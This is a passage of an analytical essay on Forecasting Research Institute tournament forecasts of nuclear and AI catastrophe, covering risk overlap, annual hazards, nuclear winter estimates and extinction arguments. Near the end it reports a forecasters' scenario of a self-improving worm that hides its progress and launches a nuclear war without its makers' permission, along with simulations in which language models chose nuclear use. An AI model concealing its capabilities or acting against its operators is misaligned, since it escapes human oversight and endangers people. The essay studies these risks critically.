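AI's share of nuclear risk lies between zero and the ceiling, depending on the fraction *f* of AI catastrophes that would happen through nuclear weapons. The overlap is *f* times the AI risk, and dividing it by the nuclear risk gives AI's share, which is 2.13*f*/4 for the superforecasters and 12*f*/8 for the domain experts.

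| Fraction of AI catastrophes that run through nuclear weapons | Superforecasters' share | Domain experts' share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 25% | 13% | 38% |

FRI did not ask for *f*, and these two values are only illustrations. The teams' summaries list nuclear weapons as one mechanism among several, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, which is some reason to doubt that *f* is close to 100%. Given the experts' medians, *f* also cannot be above two thirds, because the overlap would then be larger than the whole 8% nuclear risk.

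For the same *f*, AI's share of nuclear risk is almost three times as high on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', because the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 1.5 for the experts and about 0.53 for the superforecasters. Two people could therefore agree about how AI might start a nuclear war, and how often an AI catastrophe would take that form, and still disagree about how much of the nuclear risk is due to AI.

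The result is quite different for extinction. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. If only a tenth of the AI extinction risk came through nuclear weapons, that would be 0.038 percentage points, about half of the nuclear risk. With the experts' estimates of 3% and 0.55%, the share would be similar, at 55%. The fraction could not be as high as a quarter under either group's estimates, because the overlap would then exceed the entire nuclear risk.

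The 2022 answers are compatible with the view that AI adds little to the risk of nuclear catastrophe but accounts for much of the small chance that nuclear weapons cause human extinction. That view makes some sense if a hostile AI system would hunt down the survivors of a nuclear war. But such a system would probably have other ways to kill them, in which case the but-for test might not count the extinction as nuclear.

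### Why medians are shaky ground for this arithmetic

All these calculations treat a group's medians as if one person held them. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 4% and 10% for nuclear weapons, and their answers for AI are 0.1%, 2% and 5% in some order. The medians are 4% and 2%, which suggests a ceiling of 50% on AI's share. But each forecaster's ceiling depends on which AI answer goes with their nuclear answer.

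| Who gave which AI answer | Nuclear 1% | Nuclear 4% | Nuclear 10% | Median ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the nuclear answers | AI 0.1%, ceiling 10% | AI 2%, ceiling 50% | AI 5%, ceiling 50% | 50% |
| Highest AI answer from the lowest on nuclear | AI 5%, ceiling 100% | AI 0.1%, ceiling 2.5% | AI 2%, ceiling 20% | 20% |
| Lowest AI answer from the highest on nuclear | AI 2%, ceiling 100% | AI 5%, ceiling 100% | AI 0.1%, ceiling 1% | 100% |

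The medians give the right answer in the first row because the same person is in the middle on both questions. Real participants were probably closer to that case than to the others, since those who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' 53% is therefore a reasonable guess at the typical superforecaster's ceiling. It would be better to calculate each participant's ceiling and take the median.

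The experts' ceiling on AI's share combines forecasts from two different groups, AI specialists and nuclear specialists. If the AI specialists' nuclear forecasts were close to the non-domain experts' median of 8%, their own answers would not have limited AI's share either. The nuclear specialists may have given much lower forecasts of AI risk, in which case their answers would have limited it.

### Annual hazards

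The three dates give another way to look for AI's influence. If participants expected AI to make nuclear war more likely, their nuclear forecasts should imply a higher risk per year once they expected AI to be dangerous. The useful quantity is the annual hazard, the yearly probability of an event given that it has not yet happened. If *P*₁ is the probability of a catastrophe by the first date, *P*₂ the probability by the second, and *n* the number of years between them, a constant annual hazard *h* satisfies

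*h* = 1 − [(1 − *P*₂)/(1 − *P*₁)]^(1/*n*)

The superforecasters gave a 99.5% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a nuclear catastrophe and a 98.17% chance of reaching the end of 2050 without one. Dividing the second by the first gives 98.66%, the chance of no catastrophe in the next 20 years if there is none by the end of 2030. That is equivalent to a hazard of 0.067% a year. The first period runs from mid-June 2022, when FRI's questions began to count events, to the end of 2030, about eight and a half years.

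| Annual hazard of catastrophe | Group | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Superforecasters | 0.059% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| | Domain experts (nuclear) | 0.118% | 0.123% | 0.098% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| | Domain experts (AI) | 0.041% | 0.239% | 0.153% |

The superforecasters' AI hazard rises about thirtyfold after 2030, and the AI experts' rises nearly sixfold. The nuclear hazards barely change. Like the AI hazards, they are highest in 2031–2050, but they exceed their pre-2030 levels by only 0.008 percentage points for the superforecasters and 0.005 for the nuclear experts. After 2050 they fall below their pre-2030 levels. If the superforecasters' pre-2030 nuclear hazard had stayed constant, the risk by 2100 would have been 4.5%, but they forecast 4%. The same calculation gives 8.9% for the nuclear experts, who forecast 8%.

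The simplest explanation is that participants expected AI to add little to nuclear risk. The superforecasters' figures are the better test, because hardly any of their nuclear risk before 2030 can have come from AI. Their forecast for that period therefore shows how much danger they saw without it. If that danger stayed the same after 2030, AI would account for the extra 0.008 points in 2031–2050, or about 12% of the nuclear hazard in those years. About a quarter of the AI hazard would then come from nuclear catastrophes caused by AI.

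But the rise is too small to support an estimate. If the superforecasters' median for 2030 had been 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the hazard would have fallen after 2030, from 0.071% to 0.062%. FRI's rules could also have moved some risk from the first period into the second. The deaths had to occur within a five-year period that ended before the deadline, so a war that broke out in 2029 but killed most of its victims by starvation in 2031 and 2032 would count toward the 2050 forecast but not the 2030 one.

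### Other explanations for the flat nuclear hazard

Participants may have expected nuclear danger from other sources to decline as AI increased the risk. They made their forecasts during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one team that was divided over whether to spread the probability of nuclear use evenly over time or treat the period to the end of 2024 as unusually dangerous. Someone who took the second view would expect the danger from sources other than AI to fall after 2024, so a constant total could still include a growing risk from AI.

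The superforecasters' AI forecasts limit how much of their nuclear forecast AI could account for. If the danger from other sources fell by a fifth after 2030, AI would have to supply about 30% of the nuclear hazard in 2031–2050 to bring the total up to 0.067%. More than half of the superforecasters' AI hazard would then have to involve nuclear weapons, unless AI contributed in ways that they didn't count as AI catastrophes. They also expected slightly more warheads and more nuclear-armed states by mid-century, which makes a large fall in the danger from other sources less likely. Such a fall could still be offsetting some added risk from AI, but probably not a very large amount.

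A more serious alternative explanation is that the forecasters were following a habit. Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in the past, and multiply it by the number of years. Anyone who does this will produce a flat hazard whatever they believe about AI. The superforecasters' nuclear medians are close to what this method would give. If they had settled on 4% by 2100 and spread it evenly, they would have said 0.44% by 2030 and 1.47% by 2050, and their actual medians were 0.5% and 1.83%. For AI, an even spread of 2.13% would have given 0.23% by 2030, but they said 0.01%, so they plainly thought about when AI would become dangerous. Their nuclear answers show much less sign that they considered timing, so the flatness may reflect their method more than what they expected AI to do.

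Participants may also have overlooked AI when answering the nuclear question, which did not mention it. Not all of them did, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* lists the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among the uncertainties that participants raised. FRI does not report how many people raised it or whether any of them changed a forecast because of it. In that list entry, FRI refers readers only to its comparison of the AI and nuclear forecasts, which treats them as separate risks.

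Finally, some participants may have expected AI to have large effects in both directions. If AI causes some nuclear wars through false alarms and prevents just as many by making warning systems more reliable, the hazard stays the same, even though AI is responsible for a good part of the wars that remain. A flat hazard is therefore evidence only about AI's net effect. It is weak evidence that the typical superforecaster didn't expect a modest increase, and somewhat stronger evidence that they didn't expect a large change.

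### The survey question about artificial general intelligence

In the postmortem survey, participants gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. FRI defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or bring about a comparably profound transformation. Participants answered the same questions assuming that transformative AI had arisen by 2070. FRI defined this as AI that accompanies a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

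| Median forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The first row gives tournament forecasts only from people who also answered the survey, so the superforecasters' figure is 0.225% rather than 0.38%. Hadshar compares that figure with the 1% in the second row and concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they assumed AGI.

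The comparison may be misleading. As Hadshar quotes it, the survey question was "What is the probability of human extinction", with no mention of AI as the cause and no further definition of extinction. Taken literally, it covers extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pathogens, so the answer should be compared with the superforecasters' forecast of extinction from all causes by 2100, which was also 1%. On this reading, assuming AGI made no difference. The experts' figures also match, at 6% given AGI and 6% from all causes in the tournament, though the two figures did not come from exactly the same people.

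It is unclear whether superforecasters counted extinction from all causes or only from AI. If they counted all causes, their answers imply that AGI would not make extinction more likely, even though they attributed more than a third of total extinction risk to AI. Both could be true if they were already almost sure of AGI by 2070, or thought it would reduce other dangers as much as it added its own. Their answers fit together more easily if they counted only AI. For example, someone who thinks AI could cause extinction only if AGI arrives by 2070, and puts the risk in that case at 1%, would reach 0.225% overall by giving AGI a 22.5% chance of arriving by then. The survey's other assumptions were all about AI, so respondents could easily have taken extinction to mean extinction by AI. Anyone who did would have left out nuclear extinction that AI did not cause.

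We can't infer much about nuclear weapons from either reading. The superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction was 0.074%, so if AGI doubled it, extinction from all causes would rise from 1% to about 1.07%. People who round to whole percentages would answer 1% either way, so the survey would probably have missed even a large effect of AGI on nuclear risk. It also covered only extinction, although participants thought a nuclear catastrophe that left survivors was far more likely.

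### A question that would have measured the share

FRI could have asked forecasters how likely it is that a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, if one happens, would not have happened without the substantial involvement of AI. The answer would give the share of nuclear risk that depends on AI, with no need to compare medians from separate questions. A panel could resolve the question if a catastrophe occurred, and reciprocal scoring would have worked as well here as on the tournament's other long-range questions. FRI would have needed to lengthen the one-year window in its nuclear rule to count cases where AI upset the nuclear balance over decades.

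This question would not count wars that AI prevents. To include them, FRI would have had to ask for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe with advanced AI and the probability without it. Suppose a participant gives 5% if advanced AI arrives and 2.5% if it does not, and puts the chance that it arrives at 60%. Her overall nuclear forecast is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 4%. Without AI it would be 2.5%, so AI's share is 1.5 of the 4 percentage points, or 37.5%. If she thinks AI will prevent more nuclear wars than it causes, the share is negative.

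These two conditional forecasts would need careful wording, because a nuclear war might prevent advanced AI from arriving. The worlds without advanced AI would include some in which a war in the 2040s destroyed the chip factories. Nuclear risk in the worlds without advanced AI would therefore look high for a reason unrelated to AI's effects, and the estimate of AI's share would be too low. FRI could have avoided this by asking participants to imagine that governments had halted AI development at its 2022 level, although nobody could score a forecast about a world that did not occur.

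Dividing catastrophes up by cause would not have shown how much of the nuclear risk comes from AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* describes such a division from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. AI accounts for nearly half of the probability of a global catastrophe, and nuclear war and biological risks account for most of the rest. Because this division counts each catastrophe under a single cause, a nuclear war that AI started has to go under either AI or nuclear war, and the totals don't show how likely such a war is.

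FRI later developed a method that could have been useful here. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. They then estimated how informative each question was about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. If the method were applied to nuclear catastrophe, an early question might be whether, by 2030, any nuclear-armed state will let AI assess warnings of an attack. Each participant would estimate how likely that is, and the risk of nuclear catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. A participant who gave the same risk for both cases would evidently not expect that use of AI to matter. If the two risks were far apart, researchers could learn by 2030 which estimate applies.

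## What forecasters argued about nuclear catastrophe in 2022

The teams' written rationales are the main evidence of how participants reached their forecasts. FRI staff read them and picked out the arguments that seemed most common or most influential, and those that seemed to divide people with high forecasts from people with low ones.

The rationales are an uneven record of what participants thought. They leave out unwritten arguments, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) acknowledges that some members contributed to them much more often than others. FRI's summary also refers to "some" or "many" forecasters without counting them, so a view that one energetic writer explained well may look more popular than it was. The rationales show which arguments were available to participants, but not how much each one affected the median forecasts.

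### The base rate

Participants disagreed about the base rate for nuclear catastrophe. The most common answer was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some participants instead counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one event in 77 years if the two bombings are counted together, or two if counted separately. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which makes the count zero again. One team noted that such choices could change the final estimate by a factor of ten or more.

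A count of zero leaves the probability wide open. Some participants used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have not yet happened. Suppose that the annual probability of a catastrophe is a constant *p*. The chance of 77 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^77. The rule finds the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^77 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/77 ≈ 3.9%

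The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians treat the result as an upper limit with 95% confidence. An annual risk of 3.9% would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely, so the limit rules out only forecasts above that. The superforecasters' 4% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05% a year, about 75 times lower than the limit.

Methods that produce a best guess instead of a limit also give high numbers. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without. After 77 quiet years, that gives a 1 in 79 chance of a catastrophe in the next year and a 50% chance in the next 78. No group's median was close to 50%, so the participants must have relied on other arguments for most of the reduction to 4% or 8%.

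Counting uses of nuclear weapons gives a firmer starting point, but forecasters must also judge how often use would lead to catastrophe. Treating the 1945 bombings as one event in 77 years gives a rate of 1.3% a year. At that rate, a forecast of a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2100 implies that about one use in 25 would kill a tenth of humanity. The rate also implies about a 10% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon by 2030. The superforecasters' and nuclear experts' median forecasts for a weapon killing more than 1,000 people by then were less than half that, so both groups apparently thought the 1945 bombings were a poor guide to the risk.

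Forecasters had some reason to discount the 1945 bombings of Japan. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that the bombings have doubtful relevance today, partly because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use them. Only a handful of crises since then have made nuclear use even remotely plausible. Forecasters would need many uses and near misses to learn how well calibrated they are on such questions.

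### Near misses

Many participants tried to learn more from this history by looking at near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and various false alarms. President Kennedy later put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. The cryptographer Martin Hellman has defended using near misses by comparing each year since 1945 to a coin toss that landed on tails, meaning no nuclear war. The coin is probably weighted heavily towards tails if it fell flat at once each time, but the same run of tails is much less reassuring if it sometimes teetered on its edge first.

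Some participants listed the near misses and gave each a probability of having ended in nuclear conflict. Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half, so that crisis alone contributes an average of 0.43% to 0.65% a year over 77 years. That is about eight to twelve times the superforecasters' annual risk of catastrophe, though many such wars might have killed fewer than 10% of people. Ten lesser incidents would add 0.13 percentage points a year if each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear conflict, or 1.3 points if each had a 10% chance. No one can tell from data whether 1% or 10% is more accurate, and governments may be keeping other incidents secret.

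A longer list of near misses doesn't by itself change the limit on the annual risk. If there were 30 near misses and none led to war, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/30, or 10%, on the chance of war per incident. Thirty incidents in 77 years is 0.39 a year, and 10% of that is 3.9%, the same limit that came from counting years. Near misses therefore add information only through judgments about how close each one came to war. One team called adjustments based on such judgments "very subjective". Another reported that members with higher forecasts gave more weight to the Cold War's near misses and to the failings of the leaders involved. Someone with a low forecast could reply that all these incidents ended without a nuclear war, including those in which leaders behaved badly.

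### The war in Ukraine

The scenario participants mentioned most often was Russia using a nuclear weapon after a defeat in Ukraine, or when Vladimir Putin thought his regime's survival was at stake. Some argued that this war, together with tension between China and the United States, made the early 2020s unusually dangerous. Others attributed this view to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent events.

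The forecasts for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people roughly indicate which view prevailed. The superforecasters' medians were 1.5% by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2030, which imply an annual risk of about 0.6% from mid-2022 through 2024 and 0.43% from 2025 to 2030. Every expert group also gave a higher annual risk for the first period, and the nuclear experts put it at nearly double their figure for the second. The typical participant thus seems to have accepted that the war in Ukraine raised the risk, but only moderately and briefly. This would barely affect a forecast for 2100, because an extra 0.2 percentage points a year for two and a half years adds only about half a point to the chance of nuclear use, and most uses would fall far short of a catastrophe.

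### Killing a tenth of humanity

Many participants thought that a nuclear conflict could reach the catastrophe threshold, about 800 million deaths, only if the combatants fired many weapons at population centres or the smoke caused a severe nuclear winter. Some therefore ruled out terrorism as a cause, reasoning that no terrorist group could plausibly acquire hundreds of weapons. Some doubted that terrorists could acquire or use even one without a state's help. The argument leaves out the possibility that a single terrorist bomb provokes a war between states, which could have met FRI's definition of a nuclear catastrophe.

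The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, a leading nuclear winter researcher, also expects hunger to be the main killer. In his abstract for CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a lecture due on 13 October 2026, he suggests that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people and fallout a tenth as many. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions. On those figures, blast and fire alone might not kill 800 million people in a large war, so a forecast of nuclear catastrophe depends heavily on how many people nuclear winter would kill.

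Participants disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one at all. The doubters pointed out that nobody has been able to test the nuclear winter models, that soot from burning cities may not behave like the volcanic emissions used as a proxy for it, and that the results depend on assumptions about the number, type, place and season of the detonations. One team noted that most of the researchers behind the models seemed to have campaigned for arms control, but it could not tell whether their politics had influenced their modeling or they had started campaigning because of their results.

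Published estimates vary almost as widely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites Xia and colleagues, who estimate that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect much less soot and milder effects.

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, quantifies this gap in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, an early 2024 essay giving his personal views. His estimate of the soot that reaches the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive yield used against cities is 68 times as high when based on Toon's work as when based on Reisner's. Grilo also estimates how much soot would cause a global food shortage, which he defines as less than 1,910 kilocalories per person per day. If people shared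 food equally across the world, ate all edible animal feed and wasted nothing at home, the shortage would begin at about 84 teragrams (84 million tonnes) of soot. Without international food trade, it would begin at about 10 teragrams.

Dividing these amounts by the soot from an average detonation, which Grilo takes to be 121 kilotons, gives the number of weapons that would have to hit cities.

| Condition | Soot needed | Weapons, on Toon's soot estimate | Weapons, on Reisner's soot estimate |
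|---|---|---|---|
| Food shared equally worldwide | 84 teragrams | about 320 | about 22,000 |
| No international food trade | 10 teragrams | about 40 | about 2,600 |

The world had about 12,500 warheads in 2023. Participants who feared a small regional war and those who doubted that any war would be enough to cause a catastrophe could both find support in the literature. Even after settling the argument about soot, a forecaster would have to judge whether governments would keep trading food, which changes the answer by a factor of eight.

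### Nuclear winter research in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent assessment, which was published on 25 June 2025, nearly three years after the tournament. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, its scope was the atmospheric effects of plausible nuclear wars, from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers, but not fallout. National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage of the process, and recommends that US agencies support projects to compare the models systematically. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the Academies called at the launch for less focus on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

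This supports the participants who said that nobody knew how bad a nuclear winter would be, but it does little to support anyone who used that uncertainty as a reason to expect a mild one. Toon's own abstract lists similar difficult steps: the targets, the fuel in them, whether it ignites, how much smoke rises, how much of it rain washes out, and how the climate and crops respond.

New studies in 2026 mostly concerned what would happen after soot reached the stratosphere. Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter modelled a limited nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia, assuming 5 teragrams of soot, a standard amount for comparing studies of limited nuclear wars. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports that in the simulation the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average in the first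 year, with falls of up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and that the disruption lasted about six years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates additional deaths from skin cancer using earlier simulations, which also assumed a fixed amount of soot, either 5 or 150 teragrams. These studies can change a forecast of the soot's effects, but they don't resolve the dispute between Toon's and Reisner's teams over how much would reach the stratosphere.

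### Whether the extinction forecasts were far too high

Participants found extinction much harder to imagine than catastrophe. They argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere, and that isolated Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra were unlikely targets. In rationales that Grilo quotes from FRI's full report, teams observed that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer, and that even a collapse that eventually led to extinction would probably not bring the population below 5,000 by 2100. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience, agrees that remote islands are unlikely targets and that the southern hemisphere might fare better, but warns that countries under another state's nuclear protection, such as Australia, may be at higher risk.

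The argument about the deadline may explain why the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was a smaller fraction of their median for catastrophe at earlier dates. The fraction was 1/54 for 2100, 1/183 for 2050 and 1/500 for 2030. If survivors would take decades to die out, a war shortly before a deadline could rarely cause extinction in time to count.

Most participants who answered exactly zero were superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT's individual answers, finds that five to eight superforecasters answered zero for each extinction risk it tabulates. They gave at least two thirds of the zeros for each risk.

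Grilo argues that the medians for nuclear extinction were wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more. He multiplies three probabilities:

- The annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war is 1.31%. He derives it from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050.
- The chance that this leaves the world short of food is 4.22%. He ran a million simulated wars, varying the number of detonations, the fraction aimed at cities and the soot per kiloton, and counted how often the soot exceeded 84 teragrams.
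- The chance that such a shortage causes extinction is 1 in a million, because a typical mammal species lasts a million years.

The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He also uses past wars to estimate the annual chance that any war causes extinction, which he puts at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. The geometric mean of the two figures is 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion a year. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 implies an annual risk about 600,000 times as high, and the nuclear experts' median implies one about 7 million times as high.

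The first two steps together give a 0.055% annual chance of a nuclear war that leaves the world short of food, which is close to the superforecasters' annual risk of nuclear catastrophe, about 0.05%. The two events differ, since a tenth of humanity could starve while the world still produced enough food, but the similar estimates suggest that the dispute is mainly about the last two steps.

Both are weak. A species' typical lifespan reflects its risk in ordinary years, and Grilo applies it to a year of global famine. If extinction is as likely with a nuclear war as without one, nuclear war adds no risk. Grilo answers that well-fed modern humans are much less likely to go extinct than an average mammal species, and that a famine would only raise their risk to that species' level. That might be true, but he offers no evidence that one in a million is a better figure than one in ten thousand.

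The geometric mean also lets one extremely low estimate greatly lower the result. An ordinary average of his two estimates would be 47 times higher. The ordinary average is usually the right one for decisions under uncertainty, because it counts a possible substantial risk in proportion to its probability. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is practically zero, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000 a year, should act as if it were 1 in a million a year. That is about 170,000 times Grilo's figure and within a factor of four of the superforecasters'.

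Grilo accepts that a model's own errors can outweigh the risk it calculates. He replies that unknown factors could lower the true risk as well as raise it, and that history makes extinction through war astronomically unlikely. The first reply doesn't help much, because the estimate is already so close to zero that unknown factors could raise the risk far more than they could lower it.

Grilo's general complaint is better supported than his specific estimate. He cites a guess by Luke Oman, co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, that 150 teragrams of soot would have a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of causing extinction. Replacing Grilo's one in a million with Oman's upper figure, and leaving out the estimate from past wars, still gives an annual risk about 65 times lower than the superforecasters'. Grilo also suspects that people choose moderate probabilities when they don't understand a process.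 FRI's experiment with the public gives this some support, since asking for odds drastically cut the median extinction forecast. The superforecasters' 0.074% by 2100 could well be ten or a hundred times too high, but Grilo's calculation doesn't justify confidence that it is hundreds of thousands of times too high.

Nuclear war might also endanger humanity indirectly, by wrecking governments, power grids and trade, or by leading states to release biological weapons. Grilo considers global collapse very unlikely. He cites an estimate that the largest possible first strike, by Russia, could destroy an area about 70% the size of Portugal. The indirect dangers are a good reason not to judge the importance of nuclear war by its extinction risk alone, but most of them do not justify the XPT's figures. For example, if a war in 2060 weakened humanity so badly that a pandemic wiped it out in 2110,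 FRI's question would not have counted the extinction.

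## Where AI entered the forecasters' arguments about nuclear war

The teams seem to have discussed nuclear war started by AI mainly when they were forecasting AI risk. Hadshar's summary of the AI arguments lists nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and six of the nine teams Hadshar quotes brought up nuclear weapons or nuclear material. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the nuclear arguments, the main disputes are about base rates, near misses and nuclear winter. AI is only one of seven further uncertainties. Others include how well people could adapt to nuclear winter and whether the taboo on using nuclear weapons has weakened.

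All participants had to forecast both risks, so presumably the same teams wrote the rationales for both. FRI's full report covers the nuclear arguments in more detail, and AI may come up more often there than in the short summary.

### What the near-silence can show

Participants could have expected AI to affect nuclear risk even if FRI did not list it as a main argument. An assumption shared by a whole team could have raised all its members' forecasts without being debated. Some participants may also have covered AI-started wars under the AI question and left them out of the nuclear discussion to avoid double-counting.

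A team's failure to mention AI is still some evidence that it didn't expect AI to add to nuclear risk, but the strength of that evidence depends on how large an addition we are considering. Suppose a team would mention AI 90% of the time if it expected AI to cause half of all nuclear risk, 50% of the time if it expected a tenth, and 10% of the time if it expected none. Silence would then be nine times as likely from a team expecting no effect as from one expecting half, but less than twice as likely as from one expecting a tenth. These rates are invented, but they show why the nuclear summary is evidence against a widespread belief that AI dominates nuclear risk, and only weak evidence against a belief that AI adds a tenth.

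The flat annual hazards in the nuclear forecasts support the same conclusion, but they are not independent evidence, because a forecaster who reached a flat hazard by projecting the past forward would also have had no reason to mention AI.

### Which wars each question would count

The teams described several ways AI could lead to a nuclear war. An AI system might act against its operators, or it might mislead or hurry the people who decide whether to launch. AI might also change the military balance, so that governments fight a war they would otherwise have avoided. The table shows whether such a war would count under each of the tournament's catastrophe questions if it killed more than a tenth of humanity.

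| What AI does | Example from the rationales | Nuclear question | AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against its operators | A cyberweapon starts a war without permission | Yes, unless the deaths were likely even without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Misleads or hurries people | A military relies on AI to respond faster to a suspected attack | Yes | Depends on what it means for AI to cause a death |
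| Changes the military balance | AI makes a first strike more feasible | Yes | Probably not, if people made every decision |

The nuclear question would count nearly all of these wars, because the but-for test applied to the weapons and not to whoever launched them. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded accidental detonations, such as a fault that sets off a warhead in storage. It distinguishes these from deliberate launches in response to a false alarm. Its example of a false alarm is the 1983 warning of American missiles that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be false.

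The only wars that would clearly count under the AI question are those in which an AI system acted against its operators. Yet the teams that Hadshar quotes under that question wrote at least as much about militaries misusing AI as about AI escaping control. If they counted only rogue AI in their AI forecasts, they should have included wars resulting from military misuse of AI in their nuclear forecasts, but there is little sign of this in the published summary.

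### AI that acts against its operators

Team 341 described the most detailed scenario. In it, a military programme with lax safety rules builds "Stuxnet II", named after the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The new worm learns to improve itself and hides its progress. Its makers train it to override the software that supervises industrial equipment and to launch a nuclear war against a hostile government, and it passes the test. It then "decides that it wants to prove itself" in a real situation and acts on 1 May, under cover of the military parades for International Workers' Day.

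For this story to happen, a worm must reach launch systems, defeat their safeguards and stay hidden throughout. Hadshar quotes no probability for any of these steps. No AI system has to set out to exterminate humanity, because the worm does what its makers built it to do, but without their permission. The date and the parades make the story more vivid but, like any added detail, less likely.

Other participants thought governments would keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Members of team 341 with lower forecasts expected that nobody would give AI sole discretion over the weapons, because people would recognise the danger. Team 338's rationale included the view that a human would always stay in the loop. Team 344 saw no reason to give AI any access to nuclear weapons. These are good arguments against the fear that a government will delegate the decision to launch, but they don't apply to the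 worm scenario, in which the worm takes control without permission.

Later research offers some evidence of what might happen if a government did delegate. Researchers at King's College London had language models make decisions in simulated international crises. According to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The figure as reported there doesn't distinguish the use of one battlefield weapon from a full-scale attack, which would kill far more people.

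The 95% figure also applies only if a state lets a language model control its nuclear weapons in a serious crisis, which the sceptical forecasters considered very unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this happening by 2100, and the model behaves as it did in the simulations. The chance of nuclear use by this route would then be 0.95%. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2030 suggest that about one in eight deadly uses of nuclear weapons would become a catastrophe. At that ratio, delegation would add about 0.12 percentage points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2100, equal to 3% of the superforecasters' estimate of that risk. The 1% is invented, and an AI system that started a nuclear exchange might well escalate further than human leaders would. Still, anyone who claims this risk is large has to argue that delegation is likely, and the simulations provide no evidence about that.

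A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that countries won't delegate nuclear decisions to AI. No data exist from which an AI system could learn to fight a nuclear war, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. A US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Because laws can change, the commentary's main argument is political. Leaders who wouldn't let AI choose a Supreme Court justice are very unlikely to let it decide whether to start a nuclear war, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. Militaries also have little need for AI in these decisions, because nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions.

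This is a strong case against routine delegation, and it supports the sceptics on teams 338, 341 and 344, but it is less convincing about retaliation. A leader who fears that a surprise attack would kill him before he could respond may want a system that retaliates without him because he doesn't trust a successor or a general to do it. The Chinese evidence also covers only requests that the armed forces published, which might not include a secret nuclear project.

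If an AI system did seize the weapons, it probably still couldn't kill everyone with them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, describes studying this question with an engineer and a mathematician. They examined whether AI could exterminate humanity using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, leaving aside whether it would want to. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

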